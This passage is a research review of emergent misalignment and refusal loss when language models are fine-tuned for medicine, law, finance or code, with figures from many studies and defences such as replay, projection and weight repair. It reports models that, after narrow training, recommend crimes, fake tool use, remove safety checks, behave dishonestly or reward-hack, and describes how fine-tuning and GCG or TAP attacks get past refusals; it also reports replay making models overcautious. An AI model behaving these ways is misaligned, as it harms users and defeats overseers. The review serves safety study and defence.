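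Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on three kinds of advice instead of code: wrong medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. They looked for the simplest setting that still produced the effect, using models as small as 0.5 billion parameters and LoRA adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible, on a single weight matrix. A 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers were coherent. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar effect in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice.

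OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) covered more subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions and gave each one a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. An obviously wrong answer might tell people never to see a doctor, while a subtly wrong one contained more technical detail and a less obvious mistake. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked them 44 unrelated questions. Another model classified an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

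Training GPT-4o on wrong answers about any of the eight subjects made it misaligned to a similar degree, while training it on correct answers did not. Subtle mistakes had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones, which is worrying because reviewers are more likely to miss subtle ones. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that when asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

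Wang and colleagues also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for insecure code or for wrong answers about health, law or cars. A reward is only a number, so the model had no malicious text to imitate and must have produced the broader behaviour from something it had already learned.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The broader misalignment may come from the variety of characters in the pretraining text. To look for traces of these characters, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature became much more active after training on wrong answers. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening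 it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

Their explanation is that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of people. A character who gives harmful advice about medicine probably behaves badly in other ways too. Fine-tuning on wrong medical answers strengthens this character because the character makes such answers more probable, and the model then picks up the character's other bad behaviour as well. OpenAI's follow-up study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that other features, related to answering questions and giving advice, seemed to protect against this effect. Restoring them helped a misaligned model, but suppressing them in the original model did little to misalign it.

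A tiny model shows why a general trait can be easier to learn than a narrow rule. Suppose the harmfulness of an answer is

a + b × m

where m is 1 for a medical question and 0 for any other, and the training examples require a total of 2. Setting a = 0 and b = 2 would make only the medical answers harmful, and setting a = 2 and b = 0 would make all answers equally harmful. Both fit the examples perfectly, because every example is medical. Training that starts with a and b at zero changes both by the same amount at every step and ends with a = b = 1. The model's other answers are now half as harmful as its medical ones, although no example asked for this. Adding good answers to non-medical questions would push a back to 0, and only then would the model learn the narrow rule.

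Real networks are far more complicated, but there is some evidence that they have the same tendency. Soligo and colleagues, as summarised by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules to find a model that fitted the narrow examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

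In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li and colleagues dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They trained models on insecure code and on Turner and colleagues' three advice datasets, then scored the models' answers to 822 prompts from real users for malice. The closer a prompt was to the training examples, as measured by the original model's internal activity, the more malicious the answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. A switch of persona should have affected answers to near and distant prompts alike.

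They also compared how training on different data changed models internally. In Olmo, an open model, the changes from medical and financial advice were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity between the changes from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. A single feature is therefore unlikely to explain every case. Wang and colleagues had also found that different datasets activated different features, and that models trained on code tended to talk about control while those trained on advice made harmful recommendations. Their account may hold for bad advice in conversation but not for all narrow training, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause as contested.

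### How common and how realistic the effect is

In the best-known result, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after training on insecure code. That rate came from eight questions chosen because they produced interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, and asked each to complete 240 sentences on subjects such as deception and violence. They also compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general.

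GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only 2 of the 12 open models, each with over 200 billion parameters, did so in both training runs. Most models learned to write insecure code well before they became misaligned, so stopping training early could prevent misalignment while keeping an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the task. Users of GPT-4o's fine-tuning service couldn't choose a stopping point, but cutting the learning rate to 3% of its default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

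All 12 open models became misaligned after training on bad medical advice. The misalignment appeared so early that stopping training in time to prevent it meant failing to keep at least 90% of the task performance. Part of this is unsurprising, since reckless medical advice overlaps with the misalignment test's questions about harm and safety. But 7 of the 12 models also became less accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that is less closely related to the training data.

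The form of the data may explain some of the difference between code and advice. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice without changing the content. The medical advice caused less misalignment when written as code, and the insecure code caused more when written as advice. A dataset for a specialist chatbot usually consists of questions and advice, the riskier of the two forms.

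A stronger objection is that language models wrote most of these wrong answers on request. People's mistakes are less uniform, and Wang and colleagues found that training on them had much less effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on vulnerable code from public projects, poor solutions to mathematics problems and flawed answers to general questions. While the model's answers remained coherent, fewer than 1% were misaligned, and the toxic persona feature was barely active. The model soon began to give garbled answers, some of which counted as misaligned. The team did not rule out a stronger effect from human data that was more clearly malicious.

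Flawed rewards are a more realistic cause of these changes than deliberately wrong examples. Wang and colleagues tested a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tasks about 80% of the time. It gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but it more often pretended to have used tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of its task. Zhao and colleagues cite later work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which reward hacking learned in production training led to sabotage. Cursor's reward hacks were much milder, but they also arose from flawed rewards.

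### Reversing the effect

Fine-tuning on a small amount of correct data can reverse much of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, this time on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment to almost zero. A similar amount of correct health advice left only 0.5% of answers misaligned, even though it had nothing to do with code. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the unrelated data may have hidden the bad behaviour more than removed it.

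*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that models recovered after only a few good examples, but attributed most of the speed to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. Once the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Some recoveries may be incomplete. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which three common remedies reduced misalignment, but it reappeared after certain triggers, including some harmless prompts.

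Training on some good behaviours can also improve others. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved a model's behaviour on other tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B but found a much weaker effect in other models. They suspect their training data was not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

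### A domain dataset with some errors

Most professional datasets contain mistakes, so developers need to know how many mistakes are too many. Several experiments have mixed wrong answers into correct or ordinary training data, but their results conflict, partly because the experiments measured different things.

| Share of wrong data | Model and type of error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Qwen2.5 7B, medical | Honesty score 25% below the original model's |
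| 1% | Llama 3.1 8B, medical | Honesty score 8% below the original model's |
| 5% | GPT-4o, code or subtle health errors | Toxic persona feature more active, no misaligned answers |
| 25% | GPT-4o, subtle health errors | Some misaligned answers |
| 75% | GPT-4o, insecure code | Mild misalignment |

The first two results come from *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, which added wrong medical answers to general instruction data. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, 1% is only about 100 answers. The honesty score measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. This is a milder failing than recommending crimes. Adding wrong answers also did not always increase deception. On a second test, Llama was deceptive in 25.7% of cases after training on ordinary data alone, and in 21.1% when the mix included 5% wrong answers. Its score on a mathematics test was 77.41% in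 both cases, so a developer who checked only its abilities would have seen no change.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise reports that models became substantially dishonest when 1–5% of the examples were bad, and that reducing a larger share helped only slightly. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tested GPT-4o on finance, health, law and code and found noticeable effects on its moral behaviour only when more than 75% of the data was wrong. But the study is hard to rely on because it describes the effect of 10–25% errors as insignificant in one place and dramatic in another.

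These results don't support a single safe percentage of errors. The kind of error probably matters as much as the number. As with users' ratings, scattered mistakes should do less harm than errors in the same direction. A developer who lets a language model write the examples can produce thousands of such errors. Physicians or other experts can look for them in a sample of the data, and Wang and colleagues suggest prioritising data used near the end of training.

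The developer also has to test the finished model on subjects outside its field, and a short test may miss a rare problem. If 1% of answers are misaligned, 44 independent answers have only a 36% chance of including one. About 300 are needed for a 95% chance. The test should probably also include questions close to the training data, where Li and colleagues found the strongest effect. The most informative comparison is with a copy of the model trained on a corrected version of the same data. Fine-tuning on entirely correct examples can also weaken refusals, and without that copy a developer could wrongly blame the errors in the data.

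## What happens to refusals when a model is adapted to medicine, law and code

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a handful of deliberately harmful examples could undo a chat model's safety training. Even Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, could weaken it, though less. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, treat this as catastrophic forgetting. The model answers requests it used to decline but, unlike in emergent misalignment, shows no sign of harmful intent.

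Researchers usually measure changes in refusals by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model does not decline. The "attack" may be just a plain request. Two studies from 2026 reached very different results on how training on professional subjects affects refusals.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Part of the explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, as Qi and colleagues later found. Refusals tend to open with "I'm sorry" or "I can't", and a model that starts this way usually goes on to refuse. Hardly any of the thousands of answers in a medical or legal dataset open with an apology, so training on them can make the model less likely to start a refusal.

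A small shift in the opening can therefore change the whole answer. Suppose a model begins its response to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time and a direct answer 1% of the time. If domain training adds 5 to the score of direct openings for every prompt, it multiplies their odds by e⁵, or about 148. The model now answers the harmful request 60% of the time, although it has learned nothing new about harmful subjects.

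Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested whether fine-tuning removes a model's ability to refuse. They gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training on about 10,000 examples, which brought its attack success rate to zero, and then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 examples from Alpaca. The rate rose to 59.6%, but fell to 2.1% without further training when they made every answer begin with a refusal phrase. In a version trained on only 256 extra safety examples, starting answers this way reduced the rate from 85.7% to 34.9%.

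They also looked at which words each layer of the network favoured. In the fine-tuned model, refusal words still gained strength in the later layers, but words that begin a helpful answer gained more. Replacing the final layer's activity with that of the safer model restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final layer's activity almost completely determines the next token in any model.

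The form of the training data matters too. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, ranked the examples in Dolly by the size of their gradient, which measures how strongly an example pushes the weights to change. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on separate sets of 3,000 examples. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the largest gradients, to 12.7% with a random selection and to 5.8% with moderate gradients. The examples with the largest gradients were often classification tasks and questions with very short answers, where a chat model would normally write more. Training on them also moved the model back towards its pretrained version, which had never learned to refuse.

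Medical exam questions and legal classification tasks have this form, so they may weaken refusals more than their content suggests. Selecting examples carefully is unlikely to solve the problem completely. Guo, Chen and colleagues chose 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, and the attack success rate still exceeded 52%.

### Three domains in a row

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, adapted Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta released in 2023, to medical exam questions, legal reasoning and programming in turn, using LoRA and 5,000 examples of each. With no protection, the model's safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after medicine, 61.5 after law and 43.6 after code. With their method, described below, it ended at 85.2, and the average score on the domain tasks was only 1.3 points lower than with plain LoRA. The order of the domains made little difference to the unprotected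 model, which finished between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders.

The score looks like a refusal rate but is an average of three things:

safety score = [refusal rate + TruthfulQA score + (100 − bias score)] / 3

The refusal rate comes from 200 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public safety test. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and the bias score comes from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes.

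The starting figure of 91.4 is hard to believe. It is the average of three components, so they must add up to 274.2. Even if the original model refused every harmful request and showed no bias, it would need 74.2 on TruthfulQA. Scores depend on the version of the test, and Guo, Wu and Yiu describe theirs only as a truthfulness score. But other small chat models do much worse on the common multiple-choice version. The three in the second study, discussed below, scored between 37 and 53 before any domain training. An appendix to *SafeAnchor* also gives 91.4 as the original model's refusal rate. If both figures are correct, the model must have scored at least 82.8 on TruthfulQA.

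The fall is also puzzling. The average dropped by 47.8 points, so its three components lost 143.4 in total. Refusals can account for at most 100 of these, and only if the model went from refusing everything to refusing nothing. Truthfulness and lack of bias must therefore have lost at least 43.4 points between them, yet the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only 1.3. Guo, Wu and Yiu do not report the components separately, so readers cannot tell from the average how many refusals the model lost.

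One test measured refusals alone, under an automated attack called GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a request. The test used a shortened version of the attack. The unprotected model refused 31.2% of requests, and the one trained with SafeAnchor refused 78.4%. This is clearer evidence that SafeAnchor protects refusals, but without a figure for the original model, we can't tell how much the domain training reduced them.

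### 216 runs on smaller models

Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, counted refusals separately. The study trained three chat models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on medicine, law or finance, using two versions of each dataset, four training methods and three random seeds, for a total of 216 runs. One version of each dataset contained misleading statements and other disturbances, but this made no consistent difference.

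The table shows the attack success rate on 200 plain requests from HarmBench, before and after ordinary LoRA training on the undisturbed data.

| Model | Before | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| TinyLlama 1B | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

TinyLlama refused no requests before it was adapted, so its refusal rate could not fall. The other two models answered more requests after adaptation, with an average rise of 3.3 percentage points across both versions of the data. That average is small, but in the worst case, Gemma answered 3 of the 200 requests before its medical training and about 24 afterwards.

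On TruthfulQA, Gemma lost between 5.6 and 6.9 points after adaptation to medicine and finance, while Llama gained about 2 points after law and finance. Neither model lost nearly as much truthfulness or fairness as the *SafeAnchor* score implies.

An earlier version of Paramkusham's study reported that Llama 3.2 1B's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 13.0% to 70.2% after legal training. Most of that rise was a scoring error. The scoring program identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't" and "I'm sorry", typed with straight apostrophes. During training the model had started to use curly ones, so the program counted its refusals as compliance. When Paramkusham corrected the error and rescored the same answers, the rates were 8.5% before training and 10.2% after.

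Keyword matching can also count a harmful answer as a refusal. Paramkusham's program counted an answer as a refusal if its first 600 characters contained one of 24 phrases, so an answer that began "I cannot recommend this" and then gave full instructions would pass as safe. Reading a sample of the answers would catch both kinds of mistake, and it takes only an hour or two for 200 requests.

### Why the two studies differ

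The training probably explains little of the difference. Both studies trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on the same four attention matrices in each layer, with the same peak learning rate and three passes over the data. Paramkusham even used more examples per domain, between 9,502 and 15,000.

The sequence of domains explains some of the difference between the two studies. Paramkusham trained each model on a single domain, and none of the three was code, the domain that interfered most with safety in *SafeAnchor*. But medicine alone lowered the *SafeAnchor* score by 13.1 points, so the models or the scoring method must also matter.

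The same fine-tuning can weaken safety much more in one model than in another. Guo, Chen and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for two models on the same 5,000 Alpaca examples. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 44.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 7.3% to 9.1% for Qwen2.5 7B. The Llama result is roughly what *SafeAnchor* would lead us to expect, while the Qwen result is closer to Paramkusham's findings. Nobody has shown which features of a model's safety training cause the difference, so a developer can't assume that a result for one model holds for another.

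A difference in prompt format may have protected refusals in Paramkusham's models. The models learned their domains in a plain instruction format, but the harmful requests came in each model's usual chat format. Zhao and colleagues found with the goblins that a habit learned under one prompt may spread very little to others, and the same could be true of a habit of answering directly. A company that trains and deploys its model in the same format would not have this protection.

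Full fine-tuning is much riskier than LoRA, at least with little data. When Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples, the attack success rate was 75.4% after training all the weights and 2.4% after LoRA. But their full fine-tuning was unusually destructive, lowering the model's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0% with 100 examples and to 28.0% with 5,000, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A developer would normally reject such a model before testing its refusals.

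These results suggest that LoRA training on one domain is more likely to cause a moderate loss of refusals than a collapse, although some models lose far more. The *SafeAnchor* score is too hard to interpret to isolate the effect of training on three domains on refusals alone.

### Specialist models under attack

Plain requests are the easiest test of refusals, and a specialist model that passes it can still be vulnerable to attacks. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five publicly released specialist models that other developers had made from Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table shows how often attacks on these models succeeded. GCG is the same kind of attack as before, run for longer. In TAP, another language model keeps rewriting the request until it works.

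| Model | Plain requests | GCG | TAP | Harmful requests from its own field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% | 31% | 22% | 28.8% |
| Llama 2, law | 0% | 66% | 58% | 17.0% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% | 62% | 28% | 8.5% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% | 36% | 36% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% | 66% | 8% | 71.8% |

The medical Llama 2 refused all 100 plain requests from a general safety test, but failed to refuse 28.8% of harmful medical requests that used no attack. General safety tests cover topics such as weapons and hacking, but a medical model is more likely to be asked how to hide a prescribing error, for example, which may look like an ordinary professional question. The financial Gemma 2 did worst, complying with 71.8% of harmful financial requests.

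Chhabra and colleagues do not give results for the original chat models, so the table shows how safe the specialised models are but not how much the training changed their safety. Some of these weaknesses may already have been present in the original models.

The medical requests came from MedSafetyBench, which Tessa Han and colleagues published in 2024 to test models against principles of medical ethics. According to Paramkusham, it showed that public medical models often failed to meet those standards. Law and finance had no established test, so Chhabra and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 2,000 candidate requests for each field, then selected 201 for law and 142 for finance by hand. These new tests are less proven, and results aren't directly comparable across fields.

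A model adapted to medicine can still refuse unsafe medical requests. Gan and colleagues tested Google's MedGemma 1.5 4B on 466 such requests, and it refused 99% of them. Google also made the model that MedGemma was adapted from, so it could probably preserve or repeat the safety training more easily than an outside developer could.

Gan and colleagues also argue that training on code weakens safety most. Their evidence is that Qwen2.5-Coder wrote insecure code in 18% of 351 programming tasks. But writing a program with a security flaw is different from agreeing to a harmful request, and they did not test the general Qwen2.5 for comparison. The model may have learned the flaws from ordinary code, which has many such flaws.

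### Penalising changes and replaying refusals

If lost refusals are a kind of forgetting, the standard defences against forgetting should help. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested several of these defences in *Unforgotten Safety*. They first taught pretrained models to refuse, using 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked dangerous. They then trained LoRA adapters on mathematics, programming or classifying film reviews.

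Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety. Before domain training, the developer runs the model on safety examples and measures how sensitive its answers are to each weight. Domain training then minimises

task loss + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ_i,safe)²

Here θ_i is the current value of a weight, θ_i,safe is its value after safety training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i, the Fisher information, is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the safe answers with respect to that weight. If λ is 1 and two weights have F values of 10 and 0.1, moving each by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the penalty for the first and 0.0005 for the second. Training can therefore change the second weight fairly freely while keeping the first close to its safe value.

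Dark experience replay (DER) is a form of replay that stores each harmful request together with the scores that the safe model gave to every possible next token. The loss is

task loss + λ × average squared difference between the current and the stored scores

The stored scores contain more information than the text of a refusal because they also show how strongly the model preferred that refusal to other answers. Alssum and colleagues stored only 250 examples for the mathematics task, 5% of the size of the task's own data.

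The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B. A-GEM is a projection method, described in the next part. In the last column, a tenth of the mathematics data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers, as might happen if a customer uploaded bad data to a fine-tuning service.

| Method | Mathematics: attack success | Mathematics: accuracy | Code: attack success | Code: problems solved | Mathematics with 10% harmful data: attack success |
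|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% | 76.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% | – |
| DER (replay) | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% | 2.3% |
| A-GEM (projection) | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% | 16.6% |

EWC protected refusals poorly in mathematics, and in programming it prevented much of the intended learning. One possible reason is that it estimates each weight's importance separately, while refusals may depend on combinations of weights. Replay worked far better, though it lowered task scores by 2 to 3 points. The danger also depends heavily on the task, since training on film reviews with plain LoRA raised the attack success rate to only 6.2%.

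However, replay made the models overcautious. After the mathematics training with harmful data, the model trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 1.3% for plain LoRA. Such refusals would be a serious fault in medicine, where a pharmacist may need to know the lethal dose of a drug.

### When replay makes refusals worse

Paramkusham also tried replay, mixing safety examples into the domain data. In the two models with safety training, this raised the attack success rate by an average of 9.6 points compared with plain LoRA. For Gemma's medical training, the increase was 44.7 points. Results also varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed. Three such runs of Gemma's financial training ended with attack success rates of 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5%.

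The replayed examples themselves probably caused the damage. Paramkusham took them from the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, most of which are helpful replies to ordinary requests rather than refusals. An adapter trained only on such answers raised Gemma's attack success rate from 1.5% to 24.5%. For law and finance, the replay runs also used over four times as much domain data as plain LoRA, which makes the two harder to compare. But both used the same amount of medical data, and the damage was greatest in medicine.

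Alssum and colleagues tested replay under much better conditions, because they replayed the same examples they had used to teach the model to refuse. A developer who adapts someone else's chat model rarely has those examples. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) compared substitutes for them in *GR-SAP*. They fine-tuned four chat models on five tasks, replacing a tenth of the training examples with safety data. After training on medical exam questions, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 4.8% of test requests with no safety data and to 31.1% with examples from BeaverTails, a public safety collection.

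One solution is to have the chat model write the safety data itself. The model generates requests that touch on safety and answers them, a second model checks the answers, and the unsafe ones are rewritten as safe answers. With these examples, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 0.7% of the test requests. For OLMo 2, one of the few models whose original safety data is public, the generated examples worked slightly better than the original ones, averaging 0.50% harmful answers against 0.60%.

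This also affects the comparison in *SafeAnchor*. Guo, Wu and Yiu compared their method, which scored 85.2, with a simple form of replay that mixed 10% of safety data into each domain and ended with a score of 64.8. They took that data from BeaverTails, so replay with better examples might have narrowed the gap.

Paramkusham's attempt to restore safety with DPO had no effect. The loss stayed at about 0.693 throughout training, the natural logarithm of 2, which means the model learned no preference between the chosen and rejected answers. The result therefore doesn't show whether DPO could work with more data, a higher learning rate or pairs that concern safety.

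### Keeping updates away from safety directions

A projection method leaves the training data alone and corrects each update to the weights. A-GEM, which Alssum and colleagues tested, calculates two gradients at every step, g for the domain task and s for a batch of stored safety examples. If they point in conflicting directions, so that their dot product g·s is negative, it replaces g with

g − (g·s / |s|²) s

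For example, if a model had only two weights, with g = (2, −1) and s = (0, 1), the dot product would be −1 and the formula would give (2, −1) + (0, 1) = (2, 0). The model still learns by changing the first weight, but the formula removes the part of the update that would have undone its safety training. The method worked well with harmless data. With 10% harmful data, the attack success rate reached 16.6%, presumably because the task then included some of the behaviour that the safety gradient opposed.

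During training on each domain, SafeAnchor protects a fixed set of directions instead of comparing two gradients at every step. Guo, Wu and Yiu collect the gradients of 500 safety examples and find the directions along which those gradients are strongest. In a typical part of the adapter with about 131,000 parameters, roughly eight directions account for 90% of the total gradient strength. During domain training, they remove the part of every update that lies along these directions. They apply this constraint less strictly in layers that matter less for safety, and add a penalty on the KL divergence from the previous model's answers to safety prompts. After each domain, they recalculate the directions and test the model on 200 harmful requests. If refusals have fallen by more than 5%, they run a short round of replay.

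Most of the safety gain came from the projection. Its strict form raised the final safety score from 43.6 to 79.6 but lowered the domain score from 62.7 to 58.3. Loosening the rule recovered 2.5 of those 4.4 points. It also raised the safety score further, to 82.4, which is surprising because it allowed some of the updates that the strict form had blocked as dangerous.

Paramkusham summarises a more basic objection from Ponkshe and colleagues, who found that the directions in a model's weights that matter for safety can't be cleanly separated from those that matter for its general abilities. If they are right, a projection method must either block some useful learning or leave some of the safety training unprotected. The 4.4-point drop on the domain tasks under strict projection fits this view.

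The small number of safety directions doesn't resolve the objection, because a direction that matters greatly for refusals may also be needed for something else. The same applies to Guo, Chen and colleagues' finding that safety is unusually concentrated, with a single direction accounting for 49% of the sensitivity they measured, compared with 27% for science questions. The objection would be weaker if somebody trained a model on many domains this way and found that the losses didn't grow. Guo, Wu and Yiu trained on five domains, adding finance and science, and their safety score continued to fall by about 2 points per domain. Their domain scores for this run are of little help, because they are identical after medicine, law and code, even though the model should have been learning a new subject each time.

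### Repairing the weights afterwards

A company can try to restore a specialised model's refusals, most easily with a little more training. After Guo, Chen and colleagues had broken a model's refusals with 100 harmless examples, training on 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. This fits their finding that the model had kept its ability to recognise harmful requests. However, a model that refuses everything would also score zero, and in one case the repair lowered the model's score by 10.6 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

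Chhabra and colleagues repair the weights without training. Their three-step method, SPECTRA, needs both the original chat model and the specialist.

1. Run 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through the original model, average its internal activity for each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, r, associated with refusing.
2. Run harmful requests through the specialist and find which of the outputs of a weight matrix W are most active. A filter, Π, keeps only those.
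3. Change the matrix to W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W, where α sets the strength of the repair.

If the old matrix produced the output h, the new one produces

h + α (r · Πh) r

The change therefore amplifies any existing refusal signal. With α = 0.1, a signal of 5 from a harmful request rises to 5.5, while a signal of 0.2 from a harmless one rises to 0.22.

In the medical Llama 2, this reduced the success of GCG from 31% to 6% and compliance with harmful medical requests from 28.8% to 11.6%, without changing its scores on two tests of medical knowledge. In the financial Gemma 2, compliance with harmful financial requests fell from 71.8% to 7.0%, but its BoolQ score fell from 91% to 86%. GCG still succeeded 43% of the time against the legal Llama 2. Chhabra and colleagues had to choose α separately for each model. They also used AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, both to find the refusal direction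 and to test plain requests, so the results on requests from each model's own field are better evidence.

Gan and colleagues use a safer general model as a guide to adjust the specialist's internal activity while it answers, without changing its weights. Their method, CREST, lets the specialist write a few tokens and intervenes only if these look dangerous. It raised the share of safe responses from Mathstral, a mathematics model, from 92% to 96%. Older methods let the guide influence the choice of tokens directly, and the harm can outweigh the benefit. When Qwen3 8B guided Mathstral this way, Mathstral often kept writing after reaching the right answer, and its measured accuracy on school mathematics fell from 79.0% to 27.7%.

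SPECTRA seems to cause little overcaution. On 1,000 ordinary requests from Alpaca, it raised the share of wrongful refusals by an average of 0.2 percentage points, while five other methods raised it by 7.5 to 94 points. But few people would expect a model to refuse ordinary requests, so a hospital would learn more by testing it on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as a nurse asking how much insulin would kill a patient.

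## Whether reinforcement learning forgets less than training on examples

Replay and projection protect refusals by modifying supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but a developer can also use a different training method. In several recent experiments, models that learned a task through reinforcement learning kept more of their other abilities than models that learned it by copying examples. This matters most to developers who update one model repeatedly, since they can't list in advance every ability worth protecting. But nearly all the evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers.

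### Comparing models that learned equally well

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained the small chat model Qwen 2.5 3B separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For SFT, stronger models wrote the example answers in mathematics and chemistry, and the team kept only those that reached the correct result. For reinforcement learning, Qwen wrote 64 answers to each question, each rewarded with 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training method, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. The team left out the KL penalty that normally keeps a model near its starting point.

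Any method forgets little if it learns little, so the team trained dozens of models with different settings and, at each level of accuracy on the new task, looked at those that had kept the most of their earlier abilities. It used six public tests of common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, following instructions and programming to measure what the models had kept.

Scores on these tests hardly changed as reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task, but they fell with SFT. The fall was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain in accuracy came with a large drop in the test scores. Larger versions of Qwen, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, started with higher scores, but SFT on chemistry lowered them in the same way.

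### Distance from the base model

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting under either method. The best was the KL divergence between the base model and the new model on questions from the new task. A developer can calculate it without testing any old abilities.

Training a language model hundreds of times is expensive, so most of the experiments used a toy task. A small network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and it could answer an even digit with any even number. This meant that many answers were correct, as with most questions to a chatbot. The network had also learned to recognise pictures of clothing, and the experiments measured how much of that it forgot. A curve based on the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R-squared), whatever the training method. In the language models the figure was 71%.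 Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34–58% in the toy task.

If forgetting depends on distance from the base model, SFT should forget little when its examples keep the model close to that base. In the toy task, the team could calculate an ideal set of labels, which made every answer correct while moving the network as little as possible. SFT on these labels forgot even less than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. However, nobody can calculate the ideal answers for a real question.

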